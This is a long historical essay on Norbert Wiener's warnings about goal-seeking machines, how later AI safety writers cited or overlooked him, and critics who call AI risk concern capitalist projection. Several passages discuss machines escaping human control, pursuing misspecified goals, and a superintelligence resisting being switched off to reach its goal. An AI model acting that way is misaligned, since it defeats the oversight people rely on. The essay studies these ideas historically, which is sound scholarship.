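Samuel's colleagues took his side in the press. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper page from 1960 with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, other newspapers called Wiener a new and better-educated Samuel Butler. In this first public quarrel over the subject, employees of the leading computer company were disputing a warning from a critic of business. IBM had an obvious interest in reassuring the public, but that doesn't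 make Samuel wrong. Where his answer fails, it is because he addressed the machine's will and left out the programmer's mistakes.

### Goals, failsafes and critics in *God & Golem, Inc.*

Wiener developed the argument in lectures at Yale in January 1962 and at a seminar near Paris that summer, and then in *God & Golem, Inc.* In Jewish legend, the golem is a clay figure that a rabbi of Prague brings to life, and Wiener thought the machine was its modern counterpart. He asked whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. The contest makes no sense if God is all-powerful, but a limited creator might lose, as Samuel did for a time.

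He also showed that machines could copy themselves in principle. In his method, an engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into an unknown device and a set of known ones, then multiplies and averages their outputs. From the results, the engineer can work out how to combine the known devices so that they behave like the unknown one, and machinery could make these adjustments without him. Since no copy would be exact, Wiener thought machines could undergo a kind of natural selection. He discussed this as a question about creation and did not present it as a danger.

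Wiener wrote that a machine can learn any task that has a clear, objective measure of success. He compared learning without one to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning. The need for a measure limits what machines can learn, but it also tempts people to invent one where no good measure exists.

Wiener explains more fully in the book than in the article why people normally survive their own badly expressed wishes. They usually work toward a goal in stages and compare each result with what they expected, so they can turn back. They lose this protection if a machine does the comparing and nobody can inspect it until it has finished. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree. A goal-seeking machine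 "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless its designers make it do so, and they would have to foresee every step in advance. In the past, he wrote, people's lack of power had protected them from the worst effects of their folly.

Wiener doubted that "failsafe" devices could replace this foresight. Such a device makes a machine fail harmlessly, as when engineers design a pump to empty itself rather than explode. Engineers have to know what might go wrong before they can choose a harmless failure, so they cannot protect against a danger they have not recognized in this way. Wiener's example was a danger "remote but terminal" to the human race, which he thought only a careful study of society might reveal in time. He was thinking mainly of atomic war, but the same difficulty applies to any cause of human extinction, because nobody can learn from the first case.

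His remedy was to keep a person in the process as a critic. Machine translation was his main example, because nobody could write down rules for a good translation. One possible test was to have one machine translate English into Danish, have an independent machine translate it back, and check whether the English still meant the same. He called this test necessary but not sufficient, since two machines that simply copied the English text would pass it. He preferred an expert translator who would teach the machine by correcting it. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose. Later, it might need only an occasional refresher course.

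He thought the same arrangement was even more important in medicine. Machines might help a doctor find relevant signs, but a machine that made diagnoses on its own by a fixed policy would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

The proposal does not fully solve the problem Wiener had raised in 1960. A translator can work at his own speed, but a person supervising a machine that acts in thousandths of a second will either delay it or approve what he has not examined. The critic also has to know what a good result is. Wiener saw that this was impossible in the worst case, a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, because no one had ever fought one and so, he wrote, "there are no experts".

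### Why people would hand over control

The book's politics mostly concern the people who would leave the critic out, whom Wiener called gadget worshipers and found under both capitalism and communism. Such a man chooses meek, hardworking subordinates who show no initiative, and he is delighted when a machine can replace even them.

Wiener suspected a second motive, the wish to escape responsibility for a terrible decision. He saw it in shipwrecked men who draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and in the practice of giving a firing squad some blank cartridges so that no soldier can be sure he killed the prisoner. He also saw it in the defense of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps and said he was following his superiors' policies. Wiener thought a machine would serve this purpose even better, since few people could understand it and most would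 assume it was objective. He expected the official who pushed the button in "the next (and last) atomic war" to ease his conscience this way.

This goes beyond the argument about speed, because even a slow machine can escape control if the people in charge of it would rather not decide. A critic who can blame the machine for a bad result has little reason to overrule it.

The owner of the bottle factory deceives himself by accident, but other people might choose a false measure of success because they gain from it. Wiener wrote that those who predicted the fewest deaths from an atomic war could call themselves patriots. If war had become pointless, generals and admirals would be out of work, missile companies would lose an ideal market in which customers use each product only once, and the clergy would lose the enthusiasm of a crusade. So when someone programmed the war game, many people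 would be ready to ask for the £200 and "forget to mention that the son should survive", as in "The Monkey's Paw".

Wiener considered it a sin to use automation for personal profit or nuclear war. He called this sin simony, after Simon Magus, who in the Bible offers Saint Peter money for the power to work miracles. Wiener imagined how puzzled Simon must have been when Peter refused what seemed an honorable bargain, and added that most inventors had met this attitude when they declined a flattering offer from "a modern captain of industry". He himself had refused General Electric in 1949. He thought the sin lay entirely in the purpose and not in studying or building such machines, just as the Church did not object to miracles. This rule is too broad for business, because almost every manufacturer automates for profit, including the responsible managers Wiener had praised in 1954. He never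 explained how much profit a decent manufacturer might seek.

He also wrote that two hundred years earlier, the Inquisition would have condemned a scholar who claimed to make machines that could learn or reproduce. But now, he wrote, an inventor who showed a computer company that his magic was useful could cast black spells until doomsday "without the least personal risk".

Wiener's technical warning does not depend on his politics. Well-meaning engineers in a socialist factory could also program a machine for maximum production, and Soviet planners with output targets were strongly tempted to do so. His politics explain why people would ignore the warning and why he expected no help from the market.

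### Alarm at indefinite life

Wiener applied the same suspicion to medicine. He described a dinner where doctors, including a Nobel laureate, talked about treating old age as a disease. They looked forward to a time when death would come only by accident, as it seems to do with giant sequoias. Wiener found this consoling at first sight but "in reality very terrifying". He already considered overpopulation the most serious danger facing mankind.

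Wiener argued that humanity could not long survive if everyone lived indefinitely. People who could not support themselves would come to outweigh those who did the work, and the living would owe so much to the men of the past that they would be unprepared for new problems. Since it was "unthinkable" to prolong every life, doctors would have to decide who died, and every patient might come to see his doctor as his executioner.

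His first reason overlooks the doctors' proposal to cure old age itself, which might leave people of 150 still able to work. The second reason is stronger, because a society in which nobody left office or gave up property might become as rigid as the political systems he disliked. Wiener, who was then helping to design artificial limbs for disabled people, also made an ugly remark in the passage. He wrote that doctors often refused to tie the umbilical cord of "a monster", meaning a severely deformed baby, and he approved of their doing this "quietly and decently".

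The passage matters for the charge of techno-utopianism because defeating aging is one of the chief hopes of transhumanism, the T in TESCREAL. Wiener took that hope seriously as a technical possibility and feared its success. He compared it to the Monkey's Paw, since people would again be making a wish before they understood how it would come true.

### Did Wiener change his mind?

In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) contrasted Wiener's 1960 article with his 1952 paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery", which Samuel called level-headed. In the 1952 paper, Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of "an independent will" but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears proved largely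 unjustified.

Samuel attributed the earlier calm to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited because their parts were so much larger than brain cells. But Wiener still held much the same view of their size in 1964, when he estimated that a computer with the powers of a brain would fill a large office building, if not a skyscraper. This did not reassure him, because a small machine could be dangerous if it was fast and people relied on it.

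The 1952 remark is also closer to the 1960 article than Samuel believed. A factory that turns out unwanted bottles, or a war machine that wins on points, is an embodiment of human stupidity. Except in his lines about slaves and Butler, Wiener never attributed a will to machines. He did change his opinion of how much control people would keep. In 1954 he described the governing machine as helpless by itself, but in 1960 he wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, he had already warned that machines might defy people's wishes, so in 1960 he was returning to an old fear with a working example.

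Wiener also continued to fear the people who used machines. *God & Golem, Inc.* warns about machines that pursue the wrong goals and attacks people who use machines for profit and war, and its war game example is part of both arguments. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview near the end of his life, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might someday get the upper hand. He answered that there was "definitely" such a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude, and he blamed it essentially on their "intellectual laziness".

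Readers who rely on Wiener's earlier books can easily miss his final position. The introduction to an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who mocks stories about machines taking over, quotes Wiener's earlier remark that the danger comes "from what man makes of" the machine. Adamson used the 1954 passage in much the same way to correct Mandel about machines that decide without human judgment. Mandel cited *The Human Use of Human Beings*, though his own book appeared in French in 1967, seven years after the article in *Science*. Adamson quotes *God & Golem, Inc.* on another point but does not cite the 1960 article, so his correction gets Wiener's final position wrong. Mandel's version needs a smaller correction, because Wiener thought people would go on judging the machine's decisions but might do so too late to change them.

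## How AI safety writers came to cite Wiener

Wiener died in March 1964. Two months later the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the war, finished revising a paper that writers on AI risk now treat as a founding text. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

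Good listed more than a hundred references, none of them to Wiener. He knew the field, since he cited the English cyberneticist Ross Ashby, the proceedings of an American cybernetics conference and Samuel's paper on checkers. He referred readers to three earlier pieces of his own for the intelligence explosion, and he found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction".

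The omission is understandable, because Wiener never argued that machines would design better machines. Good also differed from Wiener in outlook, and began by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million, and Good thought the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes" of £10¹⁷. He admitted that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make people redundant.

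Good seems to have reached his view of the machine's aims independently. In a 1959 report for IBM, he wrote that an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Wiener gave his Chicago lecture on December 27 of that year, so Good almost certainly wrote this before he could have heard or read the lecture. He may have read Wiener's earlier books, but he did not cite them for this idea.

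### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a timeline without Wiener

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. His treatise *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) cited few predecessors, and in January 2006 he still wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite". Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, thought the treatise could have cited more than thirty earlier works, none of them by Wiener.

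Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) gives a timeline of new ideas about catastrophic AI, from Samuel Butler in 1863 to the novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993. It includes Turing, John von Neumann, Good and several works of science fiction. Wiener appears in neither the timeline nor the suggestions for further reading. Readers proposed additions, including the film *The Terminator*, but nobody proposed Wiener. One reader doubted that the project was worth the time, because knowing who first had each idea would hardly help anyone decide what to do next.

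The timeline includes Wiener's main idea but credits it to someone else. Its 1947 entry describes Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. Muehlhauser called this a "perverse instantiation", meaning that a machine fulfills a goal in a way its makers never wanted, like the monkey's paw in Wiener's favorite example. He took the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which was then unfinished. He knew this idea well and was looking for its history, but he missed it in *Science*.

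Some writers present the later ideas as descendants of Wiener's anyway. According to a book excerpt published by Urbanomic, his "old warnings have been rearticulated" as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Wiener's game-playing machine does resemble this, since it seeks only victory, but the resemblance does not show that Bostrom got the thesis from him.

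A missing citation also doesn't prove that a writer had never met the idea. Yudkowsky ignored almost everyone, and for forty years nobody cited Good's 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence. Wiener's ideas may also have arrived indirectly. In 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had taught at MIT in Wiener's last years, wrote an afterword to Vinge's story "True Names". He warned that a servant left to choose the means may misinterpret its master's goals, and gave as examples "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", both of which Wiener had used. Yudkowsky traced his own interest in the subject to reading Vinge. This is only weak evidence of a route from Wiener to Yudkowsky, since both stories were famous and Minsky did not name Wiener in the passage.

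AI's history as an academic field helps explain why its researchers came to neglect Wiener. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, and *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs* (Emerson, 2025) notes that he reportedly chose it partly to exclude Wiener, whom he seems to have found insufferable. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025), a statistics paper, quotes a harsher account in which supporters of symbolic AI, who wrote programs that reason with explicit rules, had gained control of national funding by the mid-1960s and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research".

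*We Need To Come Back From The Future* (2023), in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, suggests instead that cybernetics missed out on military funding because Wiener refused to apply it to military projects. His refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because the military funded cybernetic research at Illinois and MIT while he was refusing military work.

### The sentence of 1960

Wiener's place in the literature had changed by 2019. That year Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, published an essay called "The Purpose Put into the Machine", a phrase from Wiener's 1960 article. The essay is about superintelligent machines whose makers specified their objectives imperfectly. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell defined a failure of value alignment as people, "perhaps inadvertently", giving machines objectives "imperfectly aligned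 with our own". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes this definition directly after Wiener's sentence about purpose.

Russell and Andrew Critch's paper *TASRA* (2023) also places Wiener in a history of the subject. It names Butler and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek as the first to recognize the danger, in fiction, followed by the scientists Turing, Wiener and Good, who warned of it. It credits Wiener with tracing the risk to the difficulty of putting the right purpose into a machine. The paper classifies most risks by what a technology's makers intend and whether the technology serves those intentions. Wiener's attacks on generals and employers would fit this scheme well, but in the historical passage Russell and Critch cite him only for the technical point.

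Other authors use the sentence in much the same way:

- *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes it to begin a discussion of what an AI should be aligned with, such as a person's intentions, preferences or values.
- *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, quotes it in full and claims that Wiener "initiated such a concern". This is too generous, since Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would take control and Butler had worried about it in 1863.
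- *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law paper, uses it to introduce the alignment problem, which it compares to the old problem of relying on someone else to act on one's behalf.
- *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a mathematical paper, lists the 1960 article as its only work by Wiener.

AI safety writers often shorten the sentence as well. The papers of 2020 and 2021 both print "interfere effectively" where Wiener wrote "efficiently interfere", and both omit the words in the middle about speed, which explain why people cannot interfere. The short version contains only the advice to choose a machine's purpose carefully. The full version also gives a reason to slow the machine down or keep the power to interrupt it, which its owner may not want to do.

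None of these passages mentions the unions, Wiener's refusal of military work or his attack on profit. That is understandable, since he wrote about those subjects mostly elsewhere. The sentence is also easy to quote on its own because it applies equally to a corporation, an army or a socialist ministry. But someone who knows Wiener only from this sentence wouldn't know that he criticized business.

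*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) is a partial exception because it gives Wiener's words a moral background, though still not a political one. It quotes a longer passage, including his warning about two agencies that communicate their purposes incompletely, and connects it with *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Following Bynum, it calls the ethics of that book strongly Aristotelian.

### Influence or anticipation

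The evidence suggests that Wiener anticipated the founders' ideas rather than influenced them. Good did not cite Wiener and seems to have reached his conclusions separately. Yudkowsky did not know of any major work to cite, and his institute's historian overlooked Wiener in 2012. The institute did run a project on Wiener's predictions about unemployment, but it treated him as a forecaster who had been wrong. The two traditions do share an ancestor in Butler. Wiener had read him, and Muehlhauser's timeline begins with him.

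There is some evidence that Wiener influenced later academic researchers. Russell took the title of an essay from him, and the 1960 sentence has shaped how many papers state the alignment problem. This shows that Wiener influenced their wording, but not that he was the reason any of them became worried, since authors often look for a distinguished predecessor after they have made up their minds. But a student who first learned of the problem from one of these papers could truthfully trace the worry at least partly to Wiener.

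Wiener's example is therefore better evidence about the idea of AI risk, which people with very different politics reached independently, than about the movement's origins. Muehlhauser gave such independent discovery as one reason to study the history.

### *Possible Minds*

Russell's essay appeared in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of twenty-five essays edited by John Brockman. Brockman asked the contributors to compare current AI with Wiener's concerns in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, so their starting point was Wiener's political writing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett began his chapter by recalling that when the book came out in 1950, computers ran on vacuum tubes and only a few were in operation.

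The philosopher Evan Selinger (2019) reviewed the collection in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*. He reports that one contributor, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, praised Wiener's moral leadership in criticizing corporations and the military and refusing their money at a cost to his career. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that writers always quote Wiener's 1960 sentence without mentioning his politics. However, Brooks used Wiener's example to criticize internet companies that exploit people's data, which is a present-day harm rather than a loss of control over AI.

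Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who worries about human extinction, noticed Wiener's politics and set them aside. He thought Wiener had "primarily warned of the social risks" and that today's debates about unemployment and biased software were "stunningly parochial" beside the danger that a superintelligent AI might make the planet uninhabitable. Tallinn also wrote that big corporations are in a sense nonhuman machines pursuing their own interests, which is close to what Wiener wrote about corporations and the djinnee. Selinger complains that this view did not lead Tallinn to any realistic way of limiting corporate power.

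The physicist Max Tegmark was closer to Wiener's fear of misuse by the powerful. He wrote that a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be like Adolf Eichmann "on steroids", because it would carry out its owner's goals whatever they were. Wiener had used Eichmann as an example of an official who blames his superiors or a machine. Tegmark compared the machine itself to Eichmann, making its obedience the danger.

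Steven Pinker drew a lesson opposite to Russell's. He credited Wiener with foreshadowing the value-alignment problem, but saw a tension between the book's two moral themes, "the liberal defense of an open society" and the dread of runaway technology. He argued that a society in which information flows back to those who govern can adapt its laws and customs to a new technology. He also argued that freedom of thought depends far more on institutions than on machines, since Britain jailed Bertrand Russell for his pacifism in the age of the wireless, and the most technologically advanced countries now score highest for democracy. Selinger found this far too optimistic. He thought rational arguments would not be enough against automated surveillance, and he favored bans on facial recognition such as San Francisco's.

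Pinker also called the newer fears about AI "self-refuting". He argued that they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rewire human brains would be too stupid to understand what people meant.

The point about testing is partly right, and Wiener wanted human critics for the same reason. But it does not help with Wiener's war machine, and his bottle factory did its damage without being all-powerful. Pinker's other point conflicts with his own argument that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", since a machine might understand perfectly well what people meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. Wiener was worried about cases in which the open society's feedback arrives too late.

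Pinker discusses Wiener's politics at length but omits Wiener's attack on profit. His list of the things Wiener denounced includes communism, fascism, McCarthyism, militarism and authoritarian religion. It leaves out business, although the 1954 edition attacks industrialists too.

### Rival claims on Wiener

Bynum and others in computer ethics, the study of moral questions raised by computing, regard Wiener as the field's founder, a claim older than AI safety's. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) credits him with warning about AI before the term existed, and traces his criticism of technology to the atomic bomb. Its sources are *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings*, so it presents an earlier and more political Wiener than the alignment papers do. But the field's institutions also had other origins. In 1968 the physicist C. F. von Weizsäcker called for a Hippocratic oath for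 scientists, and American computer scientists had a special interest group on computers and society from 1969. Computer ethicists, like AI safety researchers, may have adopted Wiener as an ancestor partly in retrospect.

Engineers cite Wiener for his work on machines. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a machine learning textbook, proposes calling the present a "Renaissance of Cybernetics" because current systems are closer to the 1940s goal of reproducing animal intelligence than to human-level AI. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025), a critical essay, traces language models back to Wiener's wartime work on prediction. Like his method, a language model predicts what comes next from what came before, though its calculation is much more complicated than his weighted sum of past values.

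The same essay complains that the preface to the 1964 MIT reprint of Wiener's prediction monograph discussed communication systems and did not mention missiles. It sees this as part of an effort to direct attention to civilian uses, though it accepts that he turned away from thinking about an enemy. His refusal to supply that kind of work to a missile researcher had been public since 1947, so he had hardly hidden the connection.

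Critics in the humanities use Wiener against the AI companies. In September 2025, at an event about the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, the media scholar Emerson quoted Wiener's remark about competing with slave labor and his objection to regarding the brain as "a glorified digital machine". She wants to recover small, local and ecologically minded kinds of AI that researchers might have pursued instead. Wiener's view of labor suits this purpose, but his alarm about wages depended on the belief that machines could take over most human brain power, and Emerson calls its complete mechanization "factually impossible".

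Cybernetic Forests uses *God & Golem, Inc.* to argue against longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. It quotes Wiener on officials who hide behind machines and the need to face questions about purpose "again and again". It acknowledges that his thinking overlaps with AI alignment, but questions whether people at one moment can specify human purposes for all time. This is a good objection to setting a machine's goals permanently, and Wiener would have agreed.

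The newsletter's case against extinction risk is much weaker. It argues that AI is obviously no threat to human survival, because if it were, the people who sign warnings would stop building it. But Wiener had watched scientists build atomic weapons they feared. The newsletter quotes his remark that people would need a careful study of society to notice a remote danger of extinction. That remark can support both those who worry about extinction and those who want attention to present injustice.

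Writers who think fears of new technology are usually foolish have also claimed Wiener, as the first "AI doomer". According to the newsletter Pessimists Archive, his concerns have "no doubt influenced" today's warnings, and his prophecies, like Butler's, did not come true. The newsletter gives no evidence of influence, and the history of citations makes "no doubt" much too strong. It is right about his dates for mass unemployment, but not about his warning about control. He ended his 1949 essay by saying that people could be humble and live well with the help of machines, or "be arrogant and die". That warning was conditional, and it has not failed just because its condition has not yet been met. One of the newsletter's readers objected that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard such machines were to build and had never come close, but that people now have.

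## The charge that AI risk concern is pro-capitalist techno-utopianism

Pessimists Archive treats fear of AI as an old and foolish habit. Other critics ask where the fear came from and whom it helps. They make four charges, often without separating them:

- Descent: AI risk concern comes from a suspect ideology.
- Interest: people who profit from AI pay for it.
- Content: it contains capitalist or utopian assumptions.
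- Function: it helps AI companies, whatever its holders intend.

Each charge needs its own kind of evidence. Citations and memberships can show where an idea came from, but only financial records can show who paid for it. A sincere person with no money at stake may still be useful to a company, so rebutting the charge of financial interest does not rebut the charge that the concern serves companies. The critics built their case over about thirty years, beginning with an essay that was not about dangerous AI.

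### The Californian ideology

Barbrook and Cameron (1995), in *The Californian Ideology*, described a new faith that mixed "cybernetics, free market economics, and counter-culture libertarianism", which they found mainly in *Wired*, a San Francisco magazine about digital technology. Some believers expected computer networks to replace corporations with a gift economy, while others expected a perfect market in which everyone could become an entrepreneur. These hopes were incompatible, but both groups thought technology would decide the outcome, so they saw no point in political debate about the future.

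In the introduction to a 2015 reissue, *The Internet Revolution*, Barbrook recalled that the essay began when Cameron handed him a copy of *Wired* and complained about English people who would never privatize the National Health Service but accepted every free-market idea the magazine printed about the internet. Cameron also wanted the essay to be a manifesto for the Hypermedia Research Centre, which he and Barbrook had just set up at the University of Westminster.

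Barbrook and Cameron's best argument was that governments had paid for much of the development of computing, from Charles Babbage's Difference Engine in the nineteenth century to IBM's work for the Defense Department during the Korean War. California's technology industry had grown by filling orders for planes and missiles. The pair wrote that Americans had always had state planning, "but they prefer to call it the defence budget". Wiener had refused military money because he knew what it was for, while the Californians, on this account, had taken it and forgotten about it.

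AI appears in only one passage of the essay. Barbrook and Cameron thought that the search for AI revealed a "desire for the Golem", a strong and loyal slave. They linked this desire to Thomas Jefferson, a hero of *Wired*, who owned slaves and built gadgets such as a dumb waiter to limit his contact with them. They objected that people would still have to invent, build and maintain the machines. Wiener had also compared machines to golems and slaves, but he told the unions that mechanical slaves could leave workers with nothing to sell, whereas Barbrook and Cameron expected human labor to continue out of sight. They did not mention Wiener, although they put cybernetics first in their list of the ideology's ingredients.

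"The Californian Ideology" (1995) describes an optimistic faith in technology. Its "post-human" wing, the Extropians, were Californian futurists who hoped technology would free people from death and other limits. Nobody in the essay fears that machines will kill everyone. To use the essay as a critique of AI risk concern, someone would have to explain how such an optimistic faith produced a fear of extinction.

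The people the essay described answered quickly, as *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) recounts. Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, called the essay an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk". He argued that new technology becomes cheap for everyone only after rich people have bought it at high prices. This may explain why prices fall, but not who paid for the invention. Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that most of the counterculture had never been utopian about technology. The game designer Celia Pearce largely agreed with the diagnosis but thought the essay ignored the personal risks that digital workers took.

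Barbrook later admitted that the evidence was thin. He told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's course to do research in California, and had relied on books, magazines and the internet. Alice Marwick, who later studied Silicon Valley's internet companies at first hand, found much the same trust in entrepreneurs but thought it was a mistake to tie the ideology to one place.

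In the same interview, Barbrook said the Californian ideology was aimed at well-paid technical workers, to "mobilize them behind big capital", and that he saw it starting again with cryptocurrency and AI. But he also said that self-driving cars were as far as possible from the ideology, because only a large corporation could supply the computing power. The largest AI models need far more computing power, so the same reasoning applies to them. Schneider suggested that the ideology's main trick was to make a corporate project look like something else. Barbrook agreed that this was "the next step", and gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who had investors but started Amazon in a garage because Apple had started in one.

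He also thought the mixture could have arisen only in California, and certainly not in Boston. But cybernetics, its first ingredient, came from MIT, across the river from Boston.

### Wiener's readers in the counterculture

In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), the Stanford scholar Fred Turner describes, among other things, how cybernetics spread from MIT to the hippies. In 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks because they feared that America's political leaders were treating them as data. Thirty years later, computers stood for personal freedom. Turner thinks smaller and cheaper machines explain only part of this change, since an office computer can also tie an employee more closely to the company.

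His explanation begins with the wartime laboratories, where scientists, soldiers and engineers worked across the usual boundaries and learned to describe machines, living things and institutions as systems of information. Wiener's gunnery project was this kind of work. In the 1960s some young Americans found the same ideas comforting, because a world made of information seemed to promise harmony without politicians or armies.

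Turner calls these people the New Communalists and separates them from the New Left. In the interview *Don't Be Evil*, Turner (2017) said that the New Left "did politics to change politics", while the New Communalists turned away from politics and built communes. This distinction answers much of Kaplan's objection, because the technological utopians were only one wing of the counterculture. It also changes the usual story of betrayal, in which business later captured the New Communalists. Turner argues that they had welcomed technology and enterprise from the start.

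The central figure is Stewart Brand, who began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 for people going back to the land. It offered deerskin jackets, Hewlett-Packard calculators and the writings of Norbert Wiener. Members of Brand's circle later helped to create *Wired*. As a student in 1957, Brand had written in his diary that a Soviet invasion would make him "a gear" in "the Communist machine". Wiener had used much the same words about people being used as cogs, but he counted corporations among the machines and looked to unions for help, while Brand looked to individual freedom and better tools.

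Brand's circle read Wiener. In his introduction to *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture*, a chapter of Turner's book, John Brockman recalls a day in 1968 when he and Brand sat reading and underlining *Cybernetics* while Brand's wife worked on the catalog. The composer John Cage had given Brockman the copy. Fifty years later Brockman edited *Possible Minds*, so the counterculture was at least one route by which AI writers came back to Wiener.

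Turner's history complicates any use of Wiener against the critics, because it shows that he was one of the sources of Silicon Valley's ideology. But the book that Brand and Brockman underlined contains the chapter in which Wiener called the free-market theory "simple-minded", and the magazine that Brand's friends founded went on to celebrate free markets. They adopted Wiener's picture of the world without his politics. People who take up an idea may reverse its originator's opinions, which is a problem for anyone who condemns AI risk concern by its ancestry. Turner also traces the origins of the Valley's optimism, so his book is not evidence about where the fear of AI came from.

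### Fear of AI as a picture of capitalism

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, proposed a link between the optimism and the fear. He began with an example from Elon Musk. An AI told to pick strawberries improves itself until it destroys civilization and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang's argument has four steps:

1. Nobody has defined superintelligence well, so it could as easily be a kindly genie or a mathematician who proves theorems all day.
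2. Technologists nevertheless imagine one that pursues a single goal and ignores the damage.
3. Their own companies behave this way. They try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, and they accept no outside control.
4. So the imagined AI is probably a portrait of the companies, a "devil in their own image".

Chiang had wondered why an AI clever enough to conquer the world could not ask whether conquest was a good idea. He then decided that corporations already lacked this insight. The people who run them may have it, but the market does not reward them for using it. He found it ironic that technologists wanted to align AI with human goals when nobody had done the same for Facebook or Amazon. He feared the power of a few companies and wanted them to rethink how they practiced capitalism without abandoning it.

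Chiang rejected the charge that the doomsayers were acting out of self-interest and thought they were probably sincere. If their fear were a trick to distract the public, he wrote, Mark Zuckerberg would be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and superintelligent machines might resemble each other, since both could pursue a goal without regard for anything else people value. But he did not see how this could show the machines were harmless. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and that does not mean engineers will never build one.

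Alexander also distrusted the diagnosis of projection, which means attributing one's own faults to others. He said therapists who use it carelessly can dismiss real complaints, and that anyone can find such resemblances. To show how easy this is, he argued that Einstein imagined stars that swallow everything around them because famous physicists swallow university budgets. He answered the question about insight with Chiang's own example, Facebook. People at Facebook know that users enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company gains nothing by acting on it. Alexander argued that an AI could likewise understand what people want and not care.

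Several of his readers defended Chiang. One said the essay was about the dangers of capitalism and took no firm position on AI. Another pointed out that companies driven mainly by profit were the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so a less ruthless economy would be part of the solution. Both had a point, but Chiang also wrote that the sincerity of the fears about AI "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat" and offered another explanation for them.

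The argument depends on the assumption that almost any form of superintelligence is equally likely, so that choosing a ruthless one needs a psychological explanation. But people who worry about AI have given reasons for expecting ruthlessness. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a machine cannot reach any goal once someone has switched it off. One of Alexander's readers argued that even Chiang's harmless mathematician might therefore want to turn everything nearby into computing equipment to prove better theorems. Chiang did not answer this reasoning. Wiener had also arrived at the same kind of machine in 1960 by thinking about war games and fairy tales, long before there were startups to model it on.

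Chiang later gave a more political version of the charge in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, reprinted in part in Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024). He wrote that AI is dangerous to the extent that it increases the power of capitalism. He expected corporations equipped with AI to harm the environment and the working class, and said that capitalism would do "whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off". *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein that people mostly fear how capitalism will use technology against them. This version is close to what Wiener wrote to Reuther about the automatic factory, and it no longer depends on guessing what is in a billionaire's unconscious. It concerns misuse by the powerful, so it does not cover an army, or a socialist ministry, that loses control of its own machine.

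### Eugenics and utopia

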